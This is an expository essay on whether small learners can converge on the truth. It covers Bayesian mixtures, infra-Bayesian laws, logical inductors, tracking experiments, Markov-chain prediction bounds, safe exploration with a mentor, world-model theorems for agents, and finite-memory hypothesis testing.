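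Defenders can answer that the learner should have had a larger pool. With "always 1/2" and "heads and tails alternate" added, and equal weights on all four hypotheses, its total loss on this sequence would be at most ln 4, or 1.39 nats. Extra hypotheses add very little log loss, but they take memory and computing time, and somebody has to think of them first. The objection has little force against the universal mixture, which already includes every computable predictor but which nobody can run, and much more against a learner small enough to build.

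### Hypotheses about part of the world

Log loss also adds up errors about everything the learner observes, including things it doesn't care about. Suppose two coins are tossed alternately, and the first lands heads 90% of the time and the second 70%. Hypothesis A is right about the second coin but treats the first as fair, while hypothesis B is right about the first but treats the second as fair. B gains an average of 0.286 nats over A with each pair of tosses, so after 100 typical pairs the odds favor B by about 2.6 trillion to 1. From then on the learner forecasts 1/2 for the second coin, although it started with a hypothesis that was exactly right about that coin.

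In AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy describes a learner that has a correct hypothesis about the even-numbered bits of a sequence but none about the odd ones. Bayesian updating can then fail to find the truth about the even bits. Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy developed with Alexander Appel, avoids this by allowing hypotheses that leave things unspecified. Each hypothesis, called a law, is a convex set of distributions instead of a single one, which means it contains every blend of its members. The agent chooses the action with the best worst-case expected result across the distributions in the law.

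Suppose an agent believes the law "the second coin lands heads with probability 0.7, and the first coin may do anything". It values a ticket paying a dollar on heads by the worst case, so the ticket is worth 70 cents for the second coin and nothing for the first. Kosoy objects to averaging over the possibilities, which might make the first ticket worth 50 cents, because it turns the set of distributions the law allows back into a single distribution. A Bayesian generally has guarantees only for environments that match the prior. If the real environment is anywhere in the set, the infra-Bayesian guarantee is that the agent's expected reward is at least the worst-case value, even if the first coin follows a rule too complicated for the agent to represent.

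The agent usually doesn't know which laws hold, so it has to learn. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* defines an agent's regret under a law as its worst-case expected loss minus the smallest worst-case expected loss that any policy could achieve. It defines a class of laws as learnable if some way of acting brings the regret under every law in the class towards zero as the agent becomes more patient. No agent can learn a class in which, under one law, the left door leads to permanent happiness and the right door to permanent misery, and under another law the doors are swapped. Kosoy proved that a class is learnable if each law has finitely many states and the agent can always get from any state to any other.

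The proof is easy to follow when a law limits only how bad each action's results can be on the day the agent takes it. An imaginary adversary called Murphy picks the worst distributions within those limits. The agent mostly takes the action with the lowest average loss so far and tries the others more and more rarely. If the best action has a worst-case loss of $v$, Murphy can't keep that action's average loss above $v$ in the long run. The agent stops favoring any action that does worse, so its own average loss also ends up at or below $v$.

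*Performance guarantees* nevertheless calls the general guarantees proved so far "pretty weak", because a policy can satisfy them and still behave foolishly. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose that an agent loses 3 points for each bad observation and can also waste 1 point a day for no benefit. It wastes the point every day while good and bad observations strictly alternate, and stops forever once the pattern breaks. Its laws limit only the daily probability of a bad observation. If a law keeps that probability below 1, the pattern soon breaks and the agent wastes little. If a law allows bad observations every day, Murphy can make the agent lose 3 points a day by producing them, but only 2.5 a day on average by alternating them with good ones. Murphy would therefore never alternate, so the policy has low regret under every law. In a real environment that happens to alternate, however,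 the agent wastes a point every day forever.

Richer laws help, even if they describe the environment only partly. Suppose the bad observations come on days whose number is square-free, meaning that no square larger than 1 divides it, and that the agent is wasteful while this pattern lasts. A law might require only that days divisible by 4 or 9 be good. Without exploiting the agent's wastefulness, Murphy could inflict an average loss of at most 2 a day. The square-free pattern would inflict about 1.82 from the observations plus 1 from the waste, so Murphy would use it. A policy with this flaw therefore has high regret under the law, so a good infra-Bayesian learner can't follow such a policy. This guarantee doesn't extend to a classical learner whose hypotheses are ordinary finite-state environments.

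The remaining problem is good events that no law explains. In an example from *Performance guarantees*, an agent has learned that a stove burns its hand. Then the rain stops and it finds a coin in its pocket. Its laws can't explain why Murphy would allow such luck, so the regret bound no longer rules out touching the stove. Adding a law that bounds the average loss from everything unrelated to the stove doesn't solve this, because the average needs a time frame. Longer and longer runs of good and bad days will violate the bound over any fixed time frame, and using the agent's whole lifetime conflicts with the definition of learnability.

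A commenter defending the theory replies that a natural learning algorithm would touch the stove only if some plausible law made that worthwhile, and that all agents have to explore. This is probably true of sensible algorithms, but the bound doesn't guarantee it. The same commenter proposed a stricter requirement and then withdrew it, because two laws can both be true even when no policy is optimal for both.

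Universal predictors may already handle the case that motivated the theory. *Performance guarantees* cites a 2011 result by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane about sequences in which every even bit is 1 and the odd bits follow any pattern, computable or not. If its forecasts are rescaled to add up to 1, the universal predictor eventually assigns a probability close to 1 to each even bit being 1. The case where the even bits are random with a fixed probability is open, according to the essay.

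### Beliefs that no quick bettor can exploit

Relative loss doesn't help a learner that can't calculate what its hypotheses imply, such as the one that knows a lamp follows the digits of π but can't compute the digit for day 100. The usual argument for probabilistic beliefs, that nobody can offer a Bayesian a set of bets that is certain to lose money, also holds only for someone who knows every consequence of their beliefs. For example, a bookmaker who has computed a digit of π can take money from a customer who hasn't.

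*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) requires protection only against bettors with limited computing time. On each day $n$, a reasoner gives its probability for each mathematical statement as the price of a share that is worth a dollar if the statement is true. A theorem prover publishes a growing list of proved statements. A trader is a rule for buying and selling at each day's prices, whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$. A trader exploits the reasoner if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. A reasoner that no such trader exploits is called a logical inductor.

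*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) proves that a computable logical inductor exists for any theorem prover by showing how to construct one. Each trader's orders must change continuously with the price, so a trader that buys a share at low prices and sells it at high ones must do neither at some price in between. If a trader would still buy at a dollar, the reasoner can set the price at a dollar, since the share will never be worth more. The algorithm combines the traders into one "supertrader", adds more of them each day, and sets prices at which the supertrader cannot profit. Without continuity, a trader could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents and leave no safe price, much as Putnam's construction defeats any computable predictor.

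Many other properties follow from this one requirement. Suppose the price of a statement kept moving between 40 and 60 cents. A trader could buy one share at 40 and sell it at 60, over and over, making 20 cents each time and never risking more than 40. Its profits would have no limit, so a logical inductor's prices must settle down. For the lamp, if no quick method of betting on those digits does better than chance, the reasoner learns to price them at about 50 cents until someone works them out. In the limit, its beliefs about an unknown sequence of bits also dominate the universal mixture:

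$$\mathbb{P}_\infty(x)\;\ge\;C\,M(x)$$

for some positive constant $C$ and every finite sequence $x$. The limiting beliefs therefore keep up with every computable predictor, to within a constant.

These guarantees hold only in the limit. The definition forbids unlimited profits, so a reasoner could quote absurd prices for its first billion days and still satisfy it. The dominance inequality applies to the limiting beliefs, which the reasoner doesn't hold on any particular day. By contrast, the bound on a Bayesian mixture's relative loss is a number that applies from the first observation.

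### Never settling

The probability that a logical inductor assigns to each statement eventually converges. Supporters of the big world hypothesis think a small learner may do better if it keeps adjusting to its latest experience and never converges, which they call tracking. Tracking is an obvious approach in a changing world, but Sutton, Koop and Silver (2007), in *On the Role of Tracking in Stationary Environments*, argue that it can also beat any converging algorithm in a world whose rules stay the same.

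Koop (2008), in *Investigating Experience*, gives the details of their first experiment. An agent wanders at random among twenty states, ten black and ten white, with each color in one block. At each step it either moves to a neighbouring state or looks at the color of its present one. It has to predict the color it would see, and its only memory is one adjustable number $w$. It gives black a probability of $y=1/(1+e^{-w})$, and after each look it updates

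$$w\;\leftarrow\; w+\alpha\,(s-y),$$

where $s$ is 1 for black and 0 for white, and α is the step size. If α shrinks over time, $w$ settles at the best fixed value, which is zero, and the agent predicts 1/2 forever. If α stays large, $w$ follows the recent colors. Koop ran each setting 30 times for 200,000 steps and measured the average log loss per look over the second half:

| Chance of looking at each step | Best fixed value of $w$ | Tracking, best step size | Fixed rule that remembers the last color |
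|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| 0.2 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.39 |

Tracking clearly beats the best fixed value of $w$. The last column follows from the rules of this world if the states form a ring, and is not one of Koop's results. When the agent looks 80% of the time, the next color it sees has a 98% chance of matching the last one. A forecaster who always uses that figure loses 0.10 nats per look, the same as the tracker, and a similar rule does slightly better than the tracker when looks are rarer. This rule never changes and needs only one bit of memory. So the experiment shows that a learner with a single adjustable number should use it to follow the present rather than store a long-run average. It doesn't show that a learner can't settle on a good rule, since it could settle on the one-bit rule.

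The second experiment used Go on a 5×5 board. Both players estimated their chance of winning from the same set of small patterns of stones. Before each game, the converging player trained on 250,000 games against itself and then kept its estimates fixed. The tracking player started each game untrained, and before every move it played 10,000 practice games from the current position. In 200 games with each set of patterns, the tracking player won 62.5% using single points, 80.5% using patterns of up to 2×2, and 86.5% using patterns of up to 3×3. It used less than half the converging player's computing time in every case.

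Koop found it slightly surprising that tracking beat convergence even with the more detailed patterns, since limited memory was supposed to be the reason for tracking. The practice games may partly explain this, because they let the tracking player search ahead from the current position, which the converging player couldn't do. Koop also reports later tests by Silver against the program GnuGo at its weakest setting. A player with only long-term estimates won 5% of its games, one with only short-term estimates won 18%, and one with both won 32%. These results suggest that a learner should both settle on what is generally true and adapt to its present situation.

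When the true distribution is fixed, a learner that tracks keeps adding to its loss. *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives a simple tracking method, least mean squares, which moves an estimate part of the way towards each new observation. Suppose a learner uses it on the 2/3 coin and moves a tenth of the way each time. Its estimate keeps fluctuating, with a standard deviation of about 0.11. This adds a loss of roughly 0.03 nats per toss, or almost 30,000 nats over a million tosses, while Laplace's rule loses at most about 6.7 nats in total. A smaller step reduces the loss but makes the learner slower to notice a change. In the black-and-white world, the largest steps did worse than not tracking at all. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) doubts that any one continually adapting algorithm will do well in every environment. Choosing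 a step size is, in effect, assuming something about how fast the world changes, so a learner that tracks still needs a good prior.

Trackers can have a relative-loss guarantee too, if the pool includes strategies that switch between hypotheses. Suppose someone might secretly swap the 2/3 coon for the 1/3 coin, or the reverse, once in 1,000 tosses. There are 2,000 strategies that either follow one coin throughout or switch once. On every sequence, a mixture that weights them equally has a total loss at most ln 2,000, or 7.6 nats, above that of the best strategy. For exactly ten swaps the bound is about 55 nats, and if swaps continue at a steady rate it grows in proportion to time. *Efficient Tracking of Large Classes of Experts* (György, Linder and Lugosi, 2012) studies predictors that compete with the best switching strategy chosen in hindsight.

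Keeping a learner adaptable can be difficult. Lewandowski and colleagues tested this with agents that observed only their own actions, each a list of 1,000 numbers. A separate predictor tried to forecast the actions, and the agent's score was its interactivity over the next ten steps, measured by how much the predictor gained from continuing to learn. Agents using deep linear networks, whose layers only multiply and add, kept their scores high by producing slowly changing waves. Agents using ReLU networks, which also set negative values to zero between layers, soon collapsed into actions with no predictable structure. Making the linear networks deeper raised their scores a lot, while making them wider raised them only slightly. Lewandowski and colleagues warn that unstable training may partly explain the gap between the two kinds of network, and none of the networks had more than four layers.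 The agents also had no outside world to predict, so the experiment tests whether a network can keep adapting but not whether adapting would give it better predictions than settling.

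## Whether there is enough time and experience to converge

If a learner's hypotheses include the true distribution and it has all the memory and computing power it needs, the convergence theorems apply, but convergence may still take too long to be useful. How long it takes depends mainly on how many unknown numbers the learner has to estimate and how much it can learn about them from its observations.

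### Twenty states

A Markov chain is a process that moves between states with probabilities that depend only on its current state. If there are $k$ states and the learner always sees the current one, each state has $k-1$ unknown probabilities, because the last follows from the others. That makes $k(k-1)$ unknowns in all. Hutter's rule for classes with continuous parameters then implies that the total expected error grows like

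$$\frac{k(k-1)}{2}\,\ln n.$$

For 20 states and a million steps, this is 190 × 13.8, or about 2,600 nats, which averages 0.0026 nats per step. Both figures leave out terms that do not grow with $n$.

Han, Jana and Wu (2021), in *Optimal prediction of Markov chains with and without spectral gap*, give a bound that includes the constants. Their learner applies a version of Laplace's rule to each state separately. If the chain has left state $i$ a total of $N_i$ times, and went to state $j$ on $N_{ij}$ of them, the learner gives $j$ a probability of $(N_{ij}+1)/(N_i+k)$ the next time it is in $i$. With 20 states, 80 departures and 30 moves to $j$, that is 31/100. On any sequence of $n$ states, the learner's extra log loss compared with someone who knows the true probabilities is at most

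$$k(k-1)\left[\ln\!\left(1+\frac{n-1}{k(k-1)}\right)+1\right]+\ln k.$$

For 20 states the bound works out as follows:

| Steps | Most the learner can lose in total (nats) | Average per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 873 | 0.87 |
| 10,000 | 1,640 | 0.16 |
| 100,000 | 2,502 | 0.025 |
| 1,000,000 | 3,376 | 0.0034 |

A forecaster who always gives the 20 states equal probabilities can lose up to 3 nats per step, so the learner has a useful guarantee within a thousand steps.

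Predictions can be poor at particular moments even when the average error is low. Suppose a machine has been off for most of a million steps, has just switched on, and now flips between two states at an unknown rate. The learner has watched throughout but has seen almost nothing of those two states. Han and colleagues use a chain like this to show that, with $k \ge 3$ states, the worst-case error at step $n$ is of order $(k^2/n)\ln(n/k^2)$. If the machine had been on throughout, the error in estimating its rate would be of order $1/n$. But it may have been on for any number of steps from one to $n$, and averaging over these possibilities gives an error of about $(\ln n)/n$, which is about 14 times larger when $n$ is a million.

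If the chain moves among its states quickly enough, the logarithm disappears and the error is of order $k^2/n$. Slow movement therefore delays learning by a logarithmic factor but doesn't prevent it, though a chain that never moves is even easier to predict.

### A hundred parts

Now suppose the world has 100 parts, each either on or off, and the learner sees all of them. The world can still be a Markov chain, but it has $2^{100}$ states, or about 1.3 × $10^{30}$. At a billion steps a second, visiting each state once would take at least 4 × $10^{13}$ years, nearly 3,000 times the age of the universe. One visit to a state isn't enough to estimate its transition probabilities. Han and colleagues' result for individual predictions applies only once $n$ is at least of order $k^2$, which here means about $10^{60}$ steps.

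The learner doesn't need to know about states that never come up. If the world cycled through the same thousand states, a learner with a suitable prior could memorize the cycle. But if the world keeps entering new states, a learner with a separate set of probabilities for each state never has any relevant experience. The add-one rule then gives every possible next state a probability of $2^{-100}$, the same as guessing each part with a fair coin, for a log loss of 69.3 nats per step.

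Someone who thinks convergence is feasible can reply that the world has structure, so a learner doesn't need to treat each state separately. Suppose the next state of each of the 100 parts depends on only three other parts, and that, given the current state, the parts change independently. Three parts have eight combinations of on and off, so each part needs eight probabilities, and 800 numbers describe the whole world. If the learner applies Laplace's rule to each of these, its total extra loss over a million steps is at most about 9,400 nats, an average of less than 0.01 nats per step for all 100 parts together. At a billion steps a second, the million steps take a millisecond.

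The learner may not know which three parts matter. Each part has 156,849 possible sets of three, and a learner that starts by giving these sets equal probability loses at most 12 extra nats per part, or 1,200 for the whole world. It has to track about 16 million sets in total, which an ordinary computer can do. If all the parts also follow the same rule, as cells do in the Game of Life, the number of unknowns doesn't grow with the number of parts, and a bigger grid gives the learner more examples at each step.

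This reply assumes that the learner can see the relevant parts. If some are hidden, the next observation may depend on observations from long ago. A learner can allow for this by basing each prediction on the last $m$ observations, but it then has $k^m(k-1)$ unknowns, which is about a billion for binary observations with $m = 30$. A compact description of the hidden parts could bring the number back down, if the learner can find one. We therefore can't infer much about how long learning takes from the number of states in the world, unless we also know how much structure the learner can use.

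### A long program and a short life

The universal predictor's total expected error is at most $K(\mu)\ln 2$, where $K(\mu)$, the length of the environment's program in bits, takes the place of the number of parameters. Suppose $K(\mu)$ is $10^{10}$ bits, or about 1.25 gigabytes, and the learner receives $10^9$ binary observations in its lifetime. The bound allows 6.9 nats of error per observation, while always forecasting 1/2 has an error of at most 0.69 nats. In general, the bound is no better than the one for always forecasting 1/2 until the learner has received more binary observations than there are bits in the program.

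The learner won't lose 6.9 nats per observation, because "always 1/2" is a short program and the mixture predicts almost as well as it does. But in this case the theorem doesn't guarantee that the learner predicts any better than that program. Having more observations than program bits isn't enough for useful learning either. If a sensor sent the learner each observation 20 times, the bound would fall to 0.35 nats per symbol, but the learner would have no more information about the world.

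Hutter has a sharper bound for errors that are still to come. Consider an environment that shows the same picture forever, where the picture takes a million bits to describe. The bound on total error is 693,000 nats, but after seeing the picture once, the learner has almost nothing left to learn. In general, the expected future error after $n$ observations is at most about

$$\big[K(\mu\mid\text{past})+K(n)\big]\ln 2,$$

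where $K(\mu\mid\text{past})$ is the length of the shortest program for the environment that can consult the past observations. This doesn't help much in the example with $10^{10}$ bits. A billion binary observations can supply only about $10^9$ of those bits, so the remaining program is still at least about 9 × $10^9$ bits long. The bound on future error is then at least 6.2 billion nats.

Hutter's remedy for short sequences is to start with existing scientific knowledge. This could shorten the remaining program much more, since a library can hold far more information than one learner observes in a lifetime. But other people took time to gather that knowledge, so the learner would be relying on their experience as well as its own.

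The learner can also predict well without learning the whole program, much of which might describe places the learner never visits or events after its lifetime. If a program of a million bits predicts almost as well as the truth over the billion observations, the universal predictor's loss exceeds that program's by at most about 693,000 nats, or less than 0.001 per observation. This argument requires such a program to exist. If the environment reveals $10^{10}$ arbitrary bits one at a time, the first billion give the learner no information about the next one.

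Nobody knows the length of the shortest program for the real world. If the laws and the distribution over starting states both have short descriptions, and these are enough, the program might be only a few thousand bits long, and the bound would become informative almost immediately. The bound is too loose to be useful within a lifetime if the program is long and no shorter one predicts nearly as well.

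### Learning by acting

An agent that acts sees only the consequences of the actions it tries. If it has five possible actions in each state of the 20-state chain, the number of unknown probabilities rises from 380 to 1,900. The agent could still estimate them if it could try every action many times in each state, but some actions might destroy it.

Much of the theory of reinforcement learning avoids the problem of irreversible mistakes by assuming that an agent can get from any state to any other. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) examines what happens without that assumption. It considers agents that are asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, meaning that the agent's expected future reward comes to match the best it could achieve from its present position. This standard is lenient, because an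 agent that falls into a trap can still meet it by doing as well as possible from there.

Cohen and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, such an agent ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. They call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose a great many of its abilities before it could no longer destroy itself. The theorem assumes that the true environment has no "heaven", meaning a course of action that leads to nearly maximal rewards forever.

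The agent must take such risks because asymptotic optimality requires it to keep trying every computable plan in every recognizable situation that keeps recurring. Suppose it tries some plan seven times and never again. Some computable environment matches everything it has seen so far but would give maximal rewards forever after an eighth attempt. The agent would behave the same way there and miss those rewards, so it wouldn't be asymptotically optimal in that environment. If a plan carries a 1% risk of destruction each time, the agent has about a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000 attempts.

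One author recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from a great enough height. He thought it unlikely and never tried it, but it bothered him that he could never settle the question.

The theorem doesn't specify when the agent will be destroyed, and it makes the strong assumption that the agent must succeed in every computable environment. An agent that already knew it was in a 20-state chain without traps could explore safely, but an agent that didn't know this couldn't safely find out by trying everything.

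A Bayesian agent may stop exploring instead, as Cohen and colleagues show with an example. One action always gives a reward of 1/2. The other gives 0 until some unknown day and 1 from then on, or else gives 0 forever. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to "forever" and spreads the rest over the possible days, with more weight on early ones. It discounts rewards by a factor of 0.9 per day. Trying the uncertain action on the first day has an expected value of at least 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. But if the agent tries it on day 100 and gets 0, the probability that the action will ever give a reward falls to 1/103. Trying again then has an expected value of at most about 0.455, so the agent stops trying. If the action starts giving rewards on day 200, the agent never discovers this, even though it gave the true hypothesis positive probability from the start.

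An agent can explore more safely by letting someone else decide what to try. Cohen and colleagues describe an agent called Mentee that sometimes hands control to a mentor, more often when it expects to learn more. They prove that Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its probability of handing over control goes to zero. The proof assumes that Mentee's hypotheses include both the true environment and the mentor's way of acting. Mentee is only as safe as its mentor, and because it is only guaranteed to match the mentor's performance, it may never learn what happens after actions the mentor avoids.

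### What an agent's competence reveals

*General agents need world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals in a finite environment must have an accurate model of that environment. Such an agent therefore can't reduce the experience it needs by doing without a model. The proof assumes that the agent sees the full state, that the transition probabilities stay fixed, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. A goal can require several steps in order, such as reaching a certain state and then taking a certain action, and the number of steps is the goal's depth. An agent has a failure rate of δ if it achieves each goal with at least 1 − δ times the highest possible probability.

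Richens and colleagues recover the environment's probabilities by asking the agent to choose between two incompatible goals. For example, they may want to know how often a particular action in one state leads to another state. The agent can succeed by starting with action A if at most $r$ of 100 later attempts lead to the target state, or by starting with action B if more than $r$ do. If the true probability is 0.3, a perfect agent starts with B when $r$ is well below 30 and with A when $r$ is well above it, so they can infer the probability from the value of $r$ at which the agent switches.

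If $P$ is the true probability and $n$ is the greatest depth at which the agent is competent, the error in the recovered probability is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For $P$ = 0.3 and goals up to depth 101, the error bound is 0.065 for a perfect agent and 0.092 for one with a failure rate of 1/2. The bound is much looser for rare events, relative to their probability. If the true probability is 1 in 10,000, the bound for a perfect agent at that depth is 0.0014, or 14 times the probability itself. An agent can therefore be competent by this standard without knowing how likely a rare accident is.

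Richens and colleagues tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible outcomes. They trained ten agents on random movement for each amount of experience. The recovery method used only the agents' choices. The average errors were:

| Steps of experience | Goals of depth 10 | Goals of depth 50 | Goals of depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
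| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 5,000 | 0.082 | 0.048 | 0.044 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

At depth 600, twenty times as much experience reduced the error by a factor of five, roughly as expected from ordinary sampling error. Increasing the depth beyond 50 made little difference, so most of the remaining error was probably in the agents' own models. The method worked even though the agents failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. But the researchers had built these agents to learn explicit models and plan with them, so the experiment tests whether the method can recover a model and does not show whether agents built in other ways form one.

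The theorem shows that an agent can become competent at deep goals only if its behaviour contains accurate information about the environment, but it doesn't show that an agent will converge. If learning the probabilities takes too long, so does becoming competent. Richens and colleagues conclude that guarantees of general competence are limited to "solvable" domains, where an agent can feasibly learn the dynamics and plan far ahead. In other domains, agents will have to keep learning as they act, at a rate limited by how fast they can interact with the environment.

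Agents whose goals concern only the next step are an exception. Richens and colleagues prove that these agents' optimal choices need not reveal anything about the transition probabilities.

Two papers from 2026 extend the theorem to agents that act at random and to environments that the agent can't fully see. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) allows random choices if the failure rate is below 1/2. An agent that tosses a coin to choose between the two goals already has at least half the best possible chance of success, so we could infer nothing about what an agent knows from a higher failure rate.

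Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough for agents that don't act at random. Suppose the agent can aim either for one success or for a run of failures. If the chance of success is 0.3, a perfect agent prefers three failures in a row (probability 0.343) to one success, but prefers one success to four failures in a row (probability 0.240). These two choices show that the chance of success is between 0.28 and 0.32. Longer runs narrow the range, and the error shrinks like $(\ln n)/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt n$.

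The result for partly hidden environments is less impressive than it sounds, because it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. The goals refer to the true states, so the agent can pursue one by moving at random until it has made enough attempts, and it may succeed without knowing that it has. The agent needs the true probability only for its first choice. Cifuentes points out that if the goals refer only to observations, an agent can be optimal without knowing the hidden world.

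In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) examines what an agent's success at goals about observations reveals. Success requires the agent to predict its observations well, but it need not identify the true transition probabilities, because different hidden environments can produce the same observable behaviour. A simple bet on whether an event will happen shows only whether the agent's forecast is above or below 1/2, so forecasts of 60% and 90% lead to the same bet. Nayebi instead has the agent choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. By varying that chance, an observer can find the point at which the agent switches.

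With ten evenly spaced lotteries and perfect choices, the typical error in the recovered forecast is at most 0.05. If the agent's choices fall short of the best possible success rate by 1% on average, this upper bound rises to 0.15. Allowing an average shortfall relaxes Richens and colleagues' requirement that the agent do well on every goal. But the method recovers only the agent's predictions about observations, which may not determine how the agent describes the hidden world.

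Nayebi also proves that an agent's memory must distinguish certain histories for the agent to perform well. Two histories can end with the same observation but call for opposite bets, each with a high chance of winning. If both leave the agent in the same memory state, it will bet the same way after each and do badly after at least one.

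## Whether a small memory prevents convergence

An exact Bayesian choosing between the 2/3 coin and the 1/3 coin needs to remember only the lead of heads over tails. But the lead has no upper limit, so a finite memory can't always hold it. Suppose the true distribution is among the learner's hypotheses and the learner can make unlimited observations, but it has a fixed number of memory states. Its next memory state depends only on its current one and the latest observation.

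### Telling two coins apart

Hellman and Cover (1970), in *Learning with Finite Memory*, found exactly how well such a learner can do with two hypotheses and independent observations. They measured its error by the fraction of the time, in the long run, that it names the wrong hypothesis. For each possible observation, take the likelihood ratio, which is its probability under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. Let γ be the largest of these ratios divided by the smallest. If the hypotheses start out equally likely and the learner has $S$ memory states, its lowest possible error is

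$$\frac{1}{1+\gamma^{(S-1)/2}}.$$

For two coins that land heads with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, the likelihood ratio is 1.5 for heads and 1/1.5 for tails. So γ is 2.25, and the error is $1/(1+1.5^{S-1})$, which is 40% with 2 memory states, 5.5% with 8, and about 8 × $10^{-12}$ with 64. Since 64 states take only six bits, distinguishing these coins requires very little memory.

Still, the error never reaches zero, so the learner never converges in the sense of the theorems. With 64 states, a learner that forecasts 0.6 or 0.4 depending on which coin it names has a long-run extra loss of about 6.5 × $10^{-13}$ nats per toss. The exact Bayesian's total extra loss is at most 0.693 nats, which the 64-state learner exceeds after about a trillion tosses.

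If the biases are 0.501 and 0.499, the error with 64 states is still 44%, hardly better than guessing. But each extra bit of memory doubles the number of states, and the error falls exponentially with the number of states, so it is about 0.03% with 11 bits and below $10^{-1800}$ with 20 bits.

Berg, Ordentlich and Shayevitz (2023), in *Statistical Inference with Limited Memory*, outline the proof that no learner can beat the formula. Call the coins A and B. For each memory state $i$, let $\lambda_i$ be the fraction of the time the learner spends there under coin A, divided by the same fraction under coin B. Number the states so that $\lambda_i$ never decreases, and draw a line between state $i$ and state $i+1$. Under either coin, the learner must cross this line upwards as often as downwards in the long run. Replacing coin B with coin A multiplies the rate of upward crossings by at most $\lambda_i$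 times the largest likelihood ratio. It multiplies the rate of downward crossings by at least $\lambda_{i+1}$ times the smallest. Since the two rates stay equal,

$$\lambda_{i+1}\;\le\;\gamma\,\lambda_i.$$

So $\lambda$ can grow by a factor of at most $\gamma^{S-1}$ over all $S$ states. A learner with error $e$ under both coins must have one state with $\lambda$ at least $(1-e)/e$ and another with $\lambda$ at most $e/(1-e)$. Therefore $((1-e)/e)^2\le\gamma^{S-1}$, which rearranges to the formula.

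A simple machine comes close to this limit. Its memory states form a row, and it moves one step right on heads and one step left on tails. Its output is the 0.6 coin in the right half of the row and the 0.4 coin in the left half. Hellman and Cover add a rule that, at either end, a toss pointing back towards the middle moves the machine only with a small probability δ. The machine therefore spends nearly all its time at the ends, where it is least likely to be wrong.

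With 8 states, a plain counter without the extra rule has an error of 16.5%. The error falls to 8.1% with δ = 0.1 and to 5.8% with δ = 0.01. But with δ = 0, the machine stays forever at whichever end it reaches first, which is the wrong one about 20% of the time if it starts near the middle. So no machine is best, because any positive δ can be made smaller to reduce the error further, though the machine then takes longer to correct a mistake. With δ = 0.01, a machine at the wrong end takes about 170 tosses on average to move one step away.

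How the learner uses its memory matters a great deal. Berg, Ordentlich and Shayevitz (2020), in *Binary Hypothesis Testing with Deterministic Finite-Memory Decision Rules*, point out that storing the tosses themselves is wasteful, since their order carries no information about the coin. For the 0.6 and 0.4 coins, the errors are:

| Memory states | Storing the latest tosses | Plain counter | Lowest possible error |
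|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 8 | 0.35 | 0.165 | 0.055 |
| 64 | 0.32 | 2 × $10^{-6}$ | 8 × $10^{-12}$ |

The plain counter uses no random numbers, while in Hellman and Cover's machine they determine when it leaves an end state. For these coins, the plain counter needs about twice as many states to reach the same error. But Hellman and Cover showed that for any number of states, there are problems where every machine with that many states and no random numbers does hardly better than guessing, while one that uses them is almost always right.

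Strong evidence reduces the need for memory. If observations can favour either hypothesis by an unlimited factor, γ is infinite and two memory states are enough to make the long-run error probability as small as we like. For example, a learner measuring a quantity with normally distributed errors can ignore everything except extreme readings. A single coin toss provides only limited evidence, so the learner needs memory to combine the results of many tosses.

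Hellman and Cover assumed that every toss has the same bias. Managoli and Prabhakaran (2026), in *Memory Constrained Adversarial Hypothesis Testing*, let an adversary choose the distribution of each observation from a set that depends on the true hypothesis. The adversary sees all earlier observations and the learner's memory states. The lowest possible error is then at least the value Hellman and Cover's formula gives for the hardest pair of distributions, one from each set. A machine with one extra state can always keep its error at or below this bound.

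Suppose the adversary can pick any bias from 0.6 to 0.9 under one hypothesis and from 0.1 to 0.4 under the other. The hardest pair to tell apart is 0.6 and 0.4, and the formula holds exactly here. Eight memory states still give an error of 5.5%, even though the coin can change at every toss in response to the learner's memory. The finite-memory result therefore doesn't require a fixed environment, provided the two sets of biases stay separated.

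### A clock is also memory

The formula assumes that the learner follows the same rule at every step. If the rule can depend on the number of tosses so far, four memory states are enough for the error to go to zero. Thomas Cover discovered this in 1969, and Koplowitz later reduced the number to three.

Cover's learner uses two bits of memory, one for its current guess and one for whether the current run of identical tosses is unbroken. It divides the tosses into blocks and checks alternate blocks for all heads and all tails. Suppose the coin's probability of heads is either 0.6 or 0.4. The learner switches its guess to 0.6 when a heads block passes the check, and to 0.4 when a tails block passes. Let the $i$-th block of each type have about $\log_2 i$ tosses. If the true bias is 0.6, the $i$-th heads block passes with probability about $i^{-0.74}$, and the $i$-th tails block with probability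 about $i^{-1.32}$. The heads probabilities sum to infinity and the tails probabilities to a finite number, so with probability 1, infinitely many heads blocks pass but only finitely many tails blocks do. The guess is therefore correct from the first heads block that passes after the last passing tails block.

The learner needs a clock to know where the blocks end. A clock that has counted $n$ tosses takes about $\log_2 n$ bits, so over an unlimited future it needs unlimited memory. Berg and colleagues therefore prefer to study learners that aren't given a clock outside their memory limit. An agent could read a clock on the wall, but the growing memory would then be in that clock.

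The clock needs little memory in practice. Counting one toss per second for the present age of the universe takes 59 bits, so Cover's method could run for that long with 61 bits. For two coins, therefore, finite memory rules out convergence over infinite time but hardly matters over any realistic running time.

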